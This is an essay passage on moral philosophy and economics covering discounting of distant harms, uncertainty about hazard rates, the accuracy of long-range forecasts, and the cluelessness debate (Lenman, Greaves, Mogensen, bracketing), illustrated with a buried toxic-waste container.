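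Nobody knows the true hazard rate, so we should average the chances of survival under each possible rate, not the rates themselves. Suppose we are equally confident in two rates, 0.1 percent and 2 percent. The chance of surviving 500 years is about 61 percent at the first rate and close to zero at the second, so the overall chance is about 30 percent. This is nearly 60 times as high as the 0.5 percent we would get by putting the average rate, 1.05 percent, into the formula.

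| Years ahead | Chance of survival, average rate of 1.05% | Chance of survival, equal credence in 0.1% and 2% | Yearly hazard at that date for those who have survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 35% | 52% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 12% | 42% | 0.14% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 30% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 18% | 0.10% |

The last column shows the effective rate falling with time. If half of 1,000 planets like ours had an annual hazard of 0.1 percent and the other half had one of 2 percent, about 452 of the safer planets would still have people on them after a century, but only 68 of the more dangerous ones would. Anyone alive then would probably be on a safer planet, and after five centuries almost all the survivors would be. The hazard on each planet stays the same, but survival is evidence that it was low to begin with. Tarsney makes the general point in *The Epistemic Challenge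 to Longtermism* that when we are unsure of the right rate, the discount at remote dates approaches the lowest rate we consider possible.

Even a small credence in a low hazard rate can greatly raise the estimated chance of survival. A pessimist who thinks the 0.1 percent annual rate is 10 percent likely and the 2 percent rate is 90 percent likely should still give humanity a 6 percent chance of surviving 500 years. If the pessimist instead used the average of the two rates, weighted by those credences, the estimated chance would be about 0.01 percent.

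A falling discount rate can make a government change its mind predictably, as it did in the example of the two projects that prevent deaths in 100 and 150 years. A rate that falls because the hazard is uncertain doesn't have this effect. With equal credence in the two hazards, the chance of reaching year 100 is 52 percent and the chance of reaching year 150 is 45.5 percent. Preventing 100 deaths in year 100 is therefore slightly better than preventing 110 in year 150, because it prevents 52 expected deaths rather than 50. When year 100 arrives, the expected numbers are 100 and about 96. The ratio is the same, so the first project is still slightly better. The government has learned by then that the hazard was probably low, but its plan had already allowed for learning this.

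### Harms that become more likely

So far, probability has fallen with time, but for many harms it rises. Suppose that each year, if the container has not leaked yet, it has a 1 percent chance of leaking. The chance that it has leaked by year t is then 1 − 0.99^t, which is 9.6 percent by year 10 and 87 percent by year 200. By year 1,000, a leak is practically certain.

Somebody who discounts because the future is uncertain would have to give this leak *more* weight over a longer period. Parfit likewise observed that many predictions are more likely to be true when they apply to the further future. This was his main objection to replacing judgments about probability with a yearly percentage, which always gives later harms less weight, whatever the facts are.

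The rise is easy to miss because people state predictions in two ways. They may predict that the container will leak *in* a given year or that it will have leaked *by* then. It is less likely to leak in year 200 than in year 10 (about 0.14 percent against 0.91 percent), because it will probably have leaked before year 200. But it is much more likely to have leaked by year 200 than by year 10. Someone deciding whether to reseal the container needs the second kind of prediction, since the exact year hardly matters to her decision.

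Over time, the growing chance of a leak raises the risk to future people, while the growing chance of extinction lowers it. If the yearly hazard of extinction is 0.1 percent, the chance that the container leaks while people still exist is 9.5 percent within 10 years and 81 percent within 200 years. The possibility of extinction lowers the 200-year figure by about six percentage points, but it remains far larger than the 10-year figure. Other containers would give other results. If the waste broke down into something harmless within fifty years, for example, a leak after that time would hurt nobody, and the total risk would stop rising.

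### Discounting for policies that make no difference

Mintz-Woo defends a positive discount rate on the grounds that many kinds of events, including extinction, could prevent a policy from having its intended effect. In his view, the weight that a cost-benefit analysis gives to a later effect can represent the probability that the policy will still make its intended difference at that time.

He has in mind the models economists use to assess climate policy, which simplify the world and leave out many possible events. An analyst may discount for an event if it meets two conditions. First, the model must leave it out, so that its probability does not depend on anything in the model, including the policy. Second, once the event has happened, the rest of the future must be equally good or bad whichever policy we chose. Extinction from an asteroid meets both conditions, since climate policy makes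 no difference once humans are extinct. A plague may fail the second, because it would kill more people in a larger population, and climate policy may influence population size.

His proof uses the expected value of a policy, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When we compare two policies, an outcome that meets both conditions contributes the same amount to each sum, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Suppose that resealing the container would save one life unless such an event intervenes, and that such an event has a 30 percent chance of intervening. The difference in expected value between resealing and not resealing is then 0.7 lives. We don't need to know how bad extinction would be to get this answer, because extinction contributes the same amount to both sums.

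For climate policy, Mintz-Woo suggests a discount rate of about 0.12 percent a year. He takes 0.1 percent from Stern for the risk of extinction. He adds 0.01 percent for the chance that humanity will leave Earth, and another 0.01 percent for the chance that people will stay but live in a way that climate policy doesn't affect, for example under domes. At this rate, an effect keeps 79 percent of its weight after 200 years and 30 percent after 1,000.

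He presents these numbers as tentative, and one of them needs correcting. He puts the upper end of a range for extinction risk at 0.42 percent a year, which he says corresponds to about a 50 percent chance of extinction by 2100. That rate gives a chance of about 30 percent. Tarsney calculates that a 50 percent chance over a full century requires about 0.69 percent a year.

The same method would give a different rate for the container. Mintz-Woo would expect this, since he says his figures apply only to particular policies and models. A later generation might find the container and reseal it, or the people of the valley might move away. Either event would make today's repair irrelevant from then on, and is surely more likely than a departure from Earth. If the yearly chance of some such event is 1 percent, the chance that today's seal will still matter in 200 years is about 13 percent. That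 is a severe discount, but it depends on facts about one valley, so it would be wrong to apply it to every harm two centuries away.

Parfit complained that a discount rate based on probability misstates our moral view, which Mintz-Woo finds odd. A bet that pays £10 for heads and nothing for tails is worth £5 to us now, but nobody concludes that the bet will pay £5. Similarly, we can count a future harm for less now while holding that, if it happens, it will be as bad as any other. Mintz-Woo is right that the two are consistent. But Parfit was partly worried about what people forget, and a number that combines extinction, domes and space travel does little to remind them what it stands for.

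Broome would rather analysts list the possible scenarios, give each a probability, and add up the results. Everybody could then see which part of the answer comes from extinction. Mintz-Woo agrees that a complete list would be ideal, but thinks it impractical, partly because it would force analysts to put a value on extinction. Both methods give the same answer when the conditions hold, so choosing between them is largely a matter of convenience.

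Broome also objects that discounting makes the badness of an event depend on who is judging it. People who lived before Julius Caesar would have had to judge his wars worse than the World Wars, simply because the World Wars were further off. Mintz-Woo answers that we know the World Wars happened, while Caesar's predecessors could only have guessed at them. This answer works as long as the discount depends only on probability. If an oracle had told the early Romans exactly what would happen in 1914 and 1939, they would have had no reason to discount the World Wars.

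Caney goes further and argues against discounting for risk at all. He thinks our response to climate change should be the same whether the probability of the harm is 100 percent or 85 percent. This view has some plausibility, since a man who sends a parcel that is 85 percent likely to poison the passengers hardly seems less guilty than one who is sure that it will. But probability must start to make a difference somewhere between 85 percent and one in a billion. Almost everything we do has some tiny chance of killing somebody, and if we had to treat a one in a billion chance as a certainty, nobody could ever drive a car.

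### When past trends stop being a guide

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) proposes a different reason for counting remote effects less. He asks whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity, given that it brings better health and higher incomes but may also let more people engineer deadly viruses. To answer, he compares costs and benefits over a very long time. He estimates the benefits from trends of the past century, but he doesn't think such trends will stay informative forever.

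Clancy uses the term "epistemic regime" for a period in which people can tell whether a policy helps or harms. He assumes that the present regime has a 2 percent chance of ending in any given year. It could end in disaster, in explosive growth, or because the world has changed too much for people to make such judgments. The chance that it lasts t years is 0.98^t, which is 36 percent for 50 years, 13 percent for a century and 1.8 percent for two centuries.

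He multiplies the well-being of future people by this probability. He adds that if we knew with certainty how a policy would affect them, their well-being would count the same as ours. He assumes that the policy changes neither the chance that the regime ends nor how well people fare afterward, so what happens after it ends cancels out of his calculation by the same subtraction that Mintz-Woo uses.

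The 2 percent is a sum of rough estimates. Clancy attributes 1.6 percentage points to AI that transforms society, 0.3 to a major break in economic trends, and 0.08 to extinction from other causes. He also considers forecasts that imply between 0.05 and 0.7 percent a year. At 0.2 percent, the present regime would have an even chance of lasting about 350 years. Its chance of lasting 200 years would be 67 percent, compared with 1.8 percent at Clancy's 2 percent. He chose the higher rate knowing that it gives more weight to the near future and so strengthens the case for pausing science. But someone who thinks both rates equally likely should put the chance of 200 more years at 34 percent, the average of the two results. When the rate is uncertain in this way, the effective annual rate falls over time.

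Clancy's rate measures how long his estimates of the benefits of science will be worth using. It would be a mistake to apply it to a harm that doesn't depend on the trends behind those estimates. The buried waste, for example, would be just as poisonous if economic growth departed from its past trend in 2060.

The rate is also inappropriate if the act we are considering might itself end the regime. For this reason, when Clancy considers whether science might destroy civilization, he drops the assumption and models the danger separately. Mintz-Woo's conditions impose the same restriction. We may discount the effects of a climate policy for the risk that an asteroid will make them irrelevant, but not the effects of a nuclear war for the risk of that war.

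### How quickly forecasts lose their accuracy

These models all take some probability as given. Whether people can estimate the probabilities of distant events well is a separate question, and researchers have some evidence on it from comparing forecasts with what later happened.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the forecasts of political and economic experts. Tarsney cites the book as evidence that even well-qualified experts often forecast very poorly, and in some areas do little better than chance. In a later book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy had fallen toward chance for forecasts five years ahead, and that nobody has shown they can predict politics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky guess.

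Tarsney thinks Tetlock may have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from his own data. He cites a 2019 review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who pointed out that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance but remained significantly above it. If forecasters answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly one year ahead and 55 percent five years ahead, they have lost most of their advantage over a coin toss, but their forecasts are still somewhat informative.

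Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) reached a harsher verdict on forecasts about technology, finding statistical evidence that long-term ones succeeded less often than random guesses. Ignorance alone can't explain this, since people who knew nothing would do about as well as random guesses. The result suggests that the forecasters tended to be wrong in the same direction, as they would be if they habitually expected new inventions too soon. Someone who knew the direction of the error could in principle correct for it.

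Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and found that they support only limited conclusions. Many were too vague to check, and many gave no probability. Without a probability, a forecaster who thought an event slightly more likely than not looks as wrong as one who was certain of it if the event doesn't happen. It is also hard to judge how difficult the questions were, which matters because a correct forecast on an easy question, such as whether France will still exist in ten years, deserves little credit.

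Even ten years is short compared with the 200 or 1,000 years of the container example. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead whose accuracy could be measured. In all the studies, accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens, and he reasonably suspects that it keeps declining over centuries. But we can't learn from them how fast it does so, or whether it levels off.

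Tarsney also mentions a theoretical reason for pessimism. In some complex systems, such as the weather, tiny initial differences produce enormous differences later. If societies behave in the same way, no realistic amount of information would let us predict their condition in the distant future. He also finds few historical cases of anyone successfully predicting events even centuries ahead, though he allows that the founders of some family fortunes may have foreseen, better than chance, how they would affect their distant heirs.

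A more recent project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, collected forecasts up to 2100. According to Clancy, it recruited 170 people. Half were "superforecasters," who had done well in earlier short-term tournaments, and half were experts on the subjects being forecast. Participants first made forecasts alone, then superforecasters discussed theirs with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organizers next merged superforecaster groups with expert groups, and finally showed everyone other groups' arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at each stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

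One question was about the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year period. These were the median answers after all the discussion:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Nobody knows yet which group is right about 2100, and the organizers could promise prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030. For some other questions they rewarded people for predicting what their peers would say, which encourages careful thought but doesn't test the forecasts against events. The tournament does show that informed people can still disagree widely after a long exchange of arguments. The gap between the two groups was much wider for extinction. From the forecasts, Clancy calculates a yearly chance of extinction from engineered pathogens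 of about 0.0002 percent for the superforecasters and 0.0228 percent for the experts. Only 14 experts answered questions of this kind.

The forecasts also fit badly with a constant yearly hazard. On Clancy's reading, the experts put the yearly chance of a large engineered pandemic at 0.18 percent until 2030, 0.35 percent from 2030 to 2050, and 0.05 percent later in the century. He warns that these changes are mostly small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, so the pattern is weak evidence. But if it is roughly right, a single percentage would be too low for 2030 to 2050 and too high afterward.

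Even if the studies are right and forecasts for the next century are nearly worthless, the harms they predict may still be likely. When a weather service has no skill, we have to estimate the chance of rain from what we already knew, such as how often it rains at this time of year. Likewise, if experts with a poor record put the chance of some disaster at 5 percent, their record is a reason to move our estimate from 5 percent toward the frequency of similar disasters, which may be higher. Poor foresight is a reason to lower our estimate of a harm only if we have reason to think that forecasters exaggerate such harms. It also means that some harms will occur that nobody has predicted.

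### Events, trends and physical processes

The forecasts in these studies are mainly about what people will do, such as how economies will grow, which governments will fall, and when somebody will build a new machine. Human behavior is the hardest thing to predict, and the results don't apply to all other forecasts.

Trends are often easier to predict than particular events. Tarsney assumes that we may be able to foresee some general trends more than a thousand years ahead, such as the expansion of civilization into space, but not the ups and downs around them. Yet a trend can look regular for decades and still be useless for predicting what happens over centuries. Clancy reports that global average life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about 0.34 years per year for several decades. If that rate continued, average life expectancy would reach 140 after two centuries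 and more than 400 by the year 3000, but the past trend alone gives us little reason to believe this will happen. Clancy also cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found a large break in the productivity trend in the 1930s, the only one since the industrial revolution. A forecast made in 1925 by extending the old trend would therefore soon have been wrong.

Some physical processes are far more predictable than either. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so 97 percent of its atoms will remain in a thousand years, whatever happens in politics. Tarsney remarks that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, he could be reasonably confident that it would still be there in a million years. Engineers know less about how a particular steel wall will corrode, but their uncertainty is about metal and groundwater, so the poor record of political experts has little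 bearing on it.

Most distant harms depend on both physical and social facts. For the container to kill somebody in 200 years, its wall must fail, people must still drink from the well, and nobody must have found a remedy. Only the first of these is an engineering question, but the social predictions required are broad. Broad predictions can be enough for moral purposes, even though Tetlock dismissed one such forecast, "there will be conflicts", as the kind that anyone can make. We can think it fairly likely that somebody will be drinking the water in 2226 without knowing who will govern the valley or what language people will speak.

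A last set of invented numbers shows how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. Suppose the old wall has a 1 percent yearly chance of failing and a new seal would cut this to 0.05 percent. Resealing then lowers the chance of a leak by about 9 percentage points over 10 years and about 77 over 200 years. Suppose a leak in the next 10 years would be 90 percent likely to kill somebody, but the average over the 200 years is only 20 percent, because people may move away or find a cure. Multiplying these figures gives the reason to reseal a strength of about 0.08 over 10 years and about 0.15 over 200. Including the later period nearly doubles the reason to act, even though we are much less sure what people will be doing then.

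A skeptic can dispute the 20 percent figure. If he thinks it should be 2 percent, the weight of the reason over two centuries falls to about 0.015, and he has a good case for spending the money elsewhere. If he thinks no figure is better founded than any other, he needs a different argument for leaving the container alone.

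## When nobody can say which act is better in the long run

A skeptic who thinks that no probability is better founded than any other can borrow an argument from James Lenman. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), Lenman attacked consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He argued that we almost never know which act that is, because most of an act's consequences lie in a future we can't foresee. Philosophers now call this cluelessness. If Lenman is right, a woman who reseals the container can't tell whether doing so will make the world better overall, even if she is certain that it will save someone's life.

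### How a delay of a few seconds spreads

A small act can change which people are born. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) imagines somebody who pauses on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time. They delay different people, who delay others in turn, including some who were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of even a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilizes the egg, so the couple will have a different child. Any difference between what that child does and what the other child would have done is then a consequence of helping the old lady. The number of people whose existence depends on that help grows with each generation.

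In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller quotes a more dramatic story from Lenman. A century before the birth of Jesus, a bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman named Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had not spared her, Hitler would never have existed.

According to MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, Lenman's reasoning runs roughly like this:

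1. Acts that change who exists usually have enormous effects that nobody can foresee.
2. Many of our most important acts change who exists, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
3. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a drop in the ocean of the actual consequences.
4. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever know which act is right.

Lenman then applied this to Hitler himself. The Holocaust vastly changed who exists, so a consequentialist could hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But we obviously do know, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false. Greaves thinks the problem affects more than consequentialists, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some importance.

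One reply is to count fewer things as consequences. In ordinary speech, we often treat a causal chain as broken when somebody else makes a free choice, so Hitler's crimes would not count as a consequence of Richard's mercy. The MIT handout includes this reply, with the objection that it may not fit the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons for feeding people in a famine don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it. And if a careless driller is likely to pierce the container's old wall in 200 years, we still have a reason to put in a stronger one, even though the driller would be acting freely.

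### Ripples on a pond

If the unseen effects were small, we could ignore them. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects may spread out and weaken until they hardly matter. He offered this cautiously, and thought that without some such assumption none of our judgments of right and wrong would be even probable. J. J. C. Smart was more confident, and in 1973 he compared remote consequences to the furthest ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

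Greaves replies that the effects of a different child being conceived do not fade. Much of what one child does, and the other would not have done, makes more difference to the world than helping one old lady once. Hájek agrees in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (2024) that the effects of even trivial acts grow with time.

Shiller gives what is probably the best modern defense of Moore. He accepts that small acts change who exists, but points out that a great many events may be genuinely random. If so, an act leaves open an enormous set of possible futures rather than leading to just one, and so does its alternative. Shiller thinks that for routine acts these two sets are like large random samples from the same population, which almost always resemble each other closely. If half of a huge population of futures contain a major war in the next century, two random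 samples of a million futures will typically differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in how often one occurs.

Shiller also uses the example of a deck of cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top makes no difference to which card we are likely to draw if somebody then shuffles the deck thoroughly. Similarly, Richard's mercy may have made Hitler's birth possible without making the twentieth century any more likely to contain someone *like* Hitler.

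The defense works only if chance is real and widespread, which Shiller treats as plausible but unproven. It also applies only to acts whose remaining futures look like a random sample. Deciding to leave toxic waste under a valley makes futures in which people there fall ill more likely, so the defense doesn't cover it. How long such deliberate differences last is a separate question.

### Why the unseen effects do not cancel out

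Another hope is that the good and bad effects cancel each other, however large each of them is. Greaves thinks this is also a mistake, and she uses the mathematics of random walks to show why. Suppose an act has n unseen effects, each of which makes the world better or worse by one unit with equal probability, independently of the others. The net total will usually be some distance from zero, and its average size grows in proportion to the square root of n. When n is large, the average is close to this:

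**average size of the net total = √(2n/π)**

| Number of unseen effects | Average size of the net total | Net total as a share of n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.08% |

The last column may explain why people expect the effects to cancel. With 10,000 effects, more than 99 percent of the good and bad cancels on average. But the remainder is still 80 times as large as a single effect, and it grows as we add more effects. If helping the old lady has a foreseeable benefit of one unit, 10,000 unseen effects have about a 49.6 percent chance of making the act harmful overall. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that one act will turn out better than another.

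### When every story has a twin

Greaves nevertheless thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. We can't compare the actual consequences of two acts, but we can compare their expected values, which depend on our credences when we choose. Suppose someone worries that helping the old lady will lead, through a long chain of delays and conceptions, to the birth of a dictator who kills a million people. We can tell the same story about leaving her at the curb. If our credence in each story is one in a billion, each adds 0.001 expected deaths to its option. These expected deaths cancel out, so the only remaining difference between the options is the old lady's safe crossing.

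In cases of simple cluelessness, for every story in which an act does harm, there is an equally likely one in which omitting the act does. Mogensen (2019) retells a report of such a case in *Maximal cluelessness*. The priest Max Tremmel said that his predecessor at the cathedral in Passau, Johann Kühberger, had once saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. If the report is true, the rescue may have led to millions of deaths. But Kühberger had no more reason to fear this from saving the boy than from letting him drown, so he was right to save him.

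Lenman thought that the reason to save a life becomes very weak when so much else is at stake. The MIT handout answers that saving someone matters just as much however many other lives may depend on the choice. Kühberger's rescue reduced expected deaths by one, and adding the same huge unknown to both options doesn't change that difference. We can still regret our ignorance. Someone who acts on expected value claims only that nothing she knows favors the alternative, not that her act will probably turn out best.

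Hájek gives another reason to rely on probabilities. He doubts that there is any fact about what would have happened if we had acted differently. Suppose you help the old lady instead of going to the pub. If the world contains real chance, nothing settles which sperm would have fertilized a given egg if you had gone to the pub. Even without chance, "going to the pub" doesn't specify the millisecond at which you would have arrived, and a tiny difference in timing could have determined whether future people were saints or tyrants. If he is right, Lenman's question about which act would have been better often has no answer, so our failure to answer it is less of a problem than it seems.

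### The Principle of Indifference

Lenman objected that the appeal to expected value relies on a false principle, the Principle of Indifference, which says that if our evidence supports two possibilities equally, we should give them equal credence. This seems right about a coin we know nothing about, but for other questions the credence it gives depends on how we divide the possibilities. In an example from Greaves, somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that its cover has a single color. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red," the principle implies a credence of one-half in red. If they are ten colors, including red, it implies one-tenth. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions.

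The problem is worst for quantities that vary continuously, because we can often measure them on more than one natural scale. Suppose we know only that a container's wall is 100 millimeters thick, corrodes at a steady rate, and will last between 100 and 1,000 years. If we spread our credence evenly over the possible lifetimes, the chance of a leak within 550 years is 50 percent. But those lifetimes correspond to corrosion rates of between 0.1 and 1 millimeter a year. If we spread our credence evenly over the rates instead, that chance is 91 percent.

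Many philosophers have abandoned the Principle of Indifference because of such puzzles. Greaves thinks this goes too far, because the puzzles refute only a completely general version of the principle, and a restricted version may still be true. Researchers who analyze medical trials often start from a "flat" distribution of credence over the possible results, so anyone who rejected all reasoning of this kind would have no grounds for trusting a doctor about what a test result means. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction, but she thinks the principle clearly applies to the twin stories.

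That seems right. The puzzle about corrosion arises because time and speed are both natural scales, and we have no reason to prefer either. The stories about the old lady come in matching pairs, and no equally natural pairing would make one act look worse. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less optimistic about defending the principle on its own merits. But she argues that all practical reasoning depends on it, so abandoning it would damage consequentialism no more than the rest of rational choice.

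Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues against Lenman on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and that we have good reason to recommend strategies based on them, however little we know about the remote effects of a single act. To illustrate this with the random walk, suppose that each rescue saves one life and also has 10,000 unseen effects, each worth plus or minus one life. A single rescue is then only about 50.4 percent likely to do more good than harm, but a policy of 10,000 rescues is 84 percent likely to do so, and a policy of a million is practically certain to. This is because the foreseeable benefits grow in proportion to the number of rescues, while the typical size of the unseen total grows only with the square root of that number.

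This calculation assumes that the unseen effects favor neither side. If they caused a net loss of two lives per rescue on average, a million rescues would be practically certain to do more harm than good. The result therefore depends on whether we have reason to suspect that the unseen effects favor one side.

### When the reasons do not match

Greaves thinks that for some choices we do have such reasons, and that they point in opposite directions. She calls this complex cluelessness and gives three conditions for it:

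- We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
- We have some reasons to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is a gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets and is ranked highly by charity evaluators because it prevents deaths so cheaply. Mogensen compares it with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. He cites a 2018 estimate that bednets can save the life of a child under five for less than $4,500. If these were the only effects, anyone who wanted to do as much good as possible would clearly have to choose the Against Malaria Foundation.

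But each child who survives also adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may later have children. However, parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. Mogensen reports that lower fertility offsets the fall in child deaths in many studies, but only partly in others. Even if we knew that bednets increase the population, we would still have to judge whether that is good. More people put more strain on the environment, but they may also produce more inventions. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that governments may provide worse health care if foreign donors pay for it.

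These considerations aren't matched by equal and opposite ones. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't symmetrical with the arguments that it has too few, and no plausible version of the Principle of Indifference would require us to give the two conclusions equal credence just because the debate is unresolved. We also can't dismiss these considerations as too small to matter. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming we should add up the well-being of everyone who might ever live. If bednets change that risk even slightly, in either direction, the change could matter far more than the lives they save today.

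Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. It is hard to find an act whose remote effects are perfectly balanced. Helping an old lady across the road may encourage passers-by to be kinder, or it may slightly prolong the life of someone who votes for bad governments, and we can't match every such tendency with an equally likely opposite. But the distinction can still be useful if we apply it to reasons instead of whole acts. The fear that helping her cross will lead to a dictator through a random series of conceptions is still matched by an equal chance that it will prevent one, even if other fears about the same act have no such match.

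Greaves thinks the complex kind is everywhere. Governments face it when they decide whether to go to war, and individuals when they choose a job or decide whether to have children or give up caffeine. Most of us make these choices without despair, accepting that we have to rely on judgment. She takes this as a sign that either people worry too much about bednets, or her three conditions don't fully explain why the bednet case troubles them.

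### Credences that are not single numbers

A possible reply is that a rational person should settle on the credence that seems best to her and choose the act with the higher expected value. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she explores the alternative that we should have imprecise credences when the evidence doesn't favor one number. Someone with imprecise credences has a set of probability assignments and stays neutral between them.

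*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers. Saving a child from malaria with bednets is worth 10, and granting a wish through Make-A-Wish is worth 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. After a gift to Make-A-Wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. After a gift to the malaria charity, the evidence allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.8.

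The gift to Make-A-Wish then has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. At a probability of 0.3, the gift of bednets has an expected value of 10 − 30 + 35 = 15, which is better. At 0.8, it has an expected value of 10 − 80 + 10 = −60, which is much worse. The gift of bednets is better only if the probability is below 0.36.

What the donor may do depends on the rule for choosing under imprecise credences. Greaves considers three:

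| Rule | When an act is permissible | Verdict on the two gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No alternative is better on *every* probability assignment in the set | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative is better on *any* probability assignment in the set | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | As under the liberal rule, an act is wrong only if the assignments agree in ruling it out and clearly permissible only if they agree in allowing it | It is indeterminate whether either is permissible |

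The last rule is simple when there are only two options, though it needs care with more. If the assignments disagree about which gift is better, there is no fact about which one the donor may choose. Greaves tentatively prefers this rule because it best explains why donors feel so uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, a donor is in much the same position as someone choosing between two equally good options, who can pick either without worrying. Under the restrictive rule, she acts wrongly whatever she does, although neither gift is cruel or shameful. But people may feel uncomfortable for many reasons, including the size of the stakes, so their discomfort is weak evidence about which rule is correct.

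Mogensen defends the liberal rule as plausible enough that we can't exclude it. He calls it the "maximality rule" and uses "liberal rule" for a stricter one, on which an act must be best on at least one assignment. He concludes that someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer saving children from malaria to granting wishes, or the reverse. He admits that he can't prove that our credences should be spread widely enough for this result, and that he relies largely on intuition.

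The maximality rule has awkward results of its own. In a case Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga, somebody offers you two bets in quick succession. The first pays $15 if a certain claim is false and costs you $10 if it is true. The second pays $15 if the claim is true and costs you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees you $5. But if your credence in the claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the maximality rule allows you to refuse each bet when it comes and end up with nothing.

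### Setting aside what we cannot judge

Anthony DiGiovanni extends the worry from particular charities to every choice. According to PhilEvents' *CFP* for an essay competition about his argument, he holds that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse for us to compare acts, whether we use precise estimates or informal best guesses. He calls this the argument from unawareness because many of the possibilities that matter have never occurred to us. For example, someone who dug a well in 1826 could not have assigned any probability to a plutonium leak, because nobody knew plutonium existed. DiGiovanni concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences cannot justifiably judge which of their acts does more good.

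Kollin and colleagues, who include DiGiovanni, propose that we can still choose by "bracketing" the effects we are clueless about, which means setting them aside and deciding based on the rest. They think this is common sense. In their donation example, the donor is clueless about which gift is better for future generations, but she knows that bednets are better for the child with malaria and that the wish is better for the other child. If she sets future generations aside, bednets are better by 10 to 1.

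They consider two versions. Bottom-up bracketing starts with individuals and sets aside everyone for whom we are clueless about which act is better. They reject it because it can recommend an act that is certain to be worse overall. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit of well-being for sure and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal. The other option gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever man would not have received the 10. We have no idea which man would benefit under which option, so we are clueless about which option is better for each of them. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets both men aside and chooses the option that is better for Ann, even though its total is always 11 and the other option's total is always 20.

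Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake by using the largest groups for which one option is clearly better. Here the largest such group is all three people, and the option with the total of 20 is clearly better for them. But even this version can rank three options in a circle, each better than the next and the last better than the first. People with such preferences may agree to a series of exchanges that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of bracketing to sequences of choices prevents this.

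Results also depend on whom or what we bracket. Because acts affect who will exist, we often can't ask whether an act is better for a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest asking instead how well things go in each region of space and time. They believe their approach favors helping people in the near term, since it is usually easier to know what helps them.

The essay competition attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*) and produced several replies in August 2026. Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni judged it, so entrants had to persuade people whose work they were criticizing.

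In a prize-winning essay, Elliott Thornley argues that we can rule out some acts even if our credences are imprecise. Suppose act A has an expected value of 10 on one probability assignment and −10 on another, act B has the reverse, and act C has −1 on both. If these are the only options, C is permissible under the maximality rule, because neither A nor B beats it on both assignments. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 0 on both, which rules out C. Thornley also argues that we can sometimes identify an act that is uniquely best on at least one assignment. Clifton liked the argument but thought this was very weak support for an act, because the same act may look terrible on the other assignments.

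Magnus Vinding objected that under the maximality rule a single assignment that ranks the acts differently can eliminate an otherwise clear preference, and he proposed degrees of preference instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the donation example, the midpoints are −22.5 for bednets and 6 for the wish, and the half-widths are 37.5 and 0. This gives a preference of 0.76 for the wish, the opposite of what bracketing recommends. The numbers are invented and aren't evidence about the real charities, but the example illustrates that the choice of method can determine which act is preferred.

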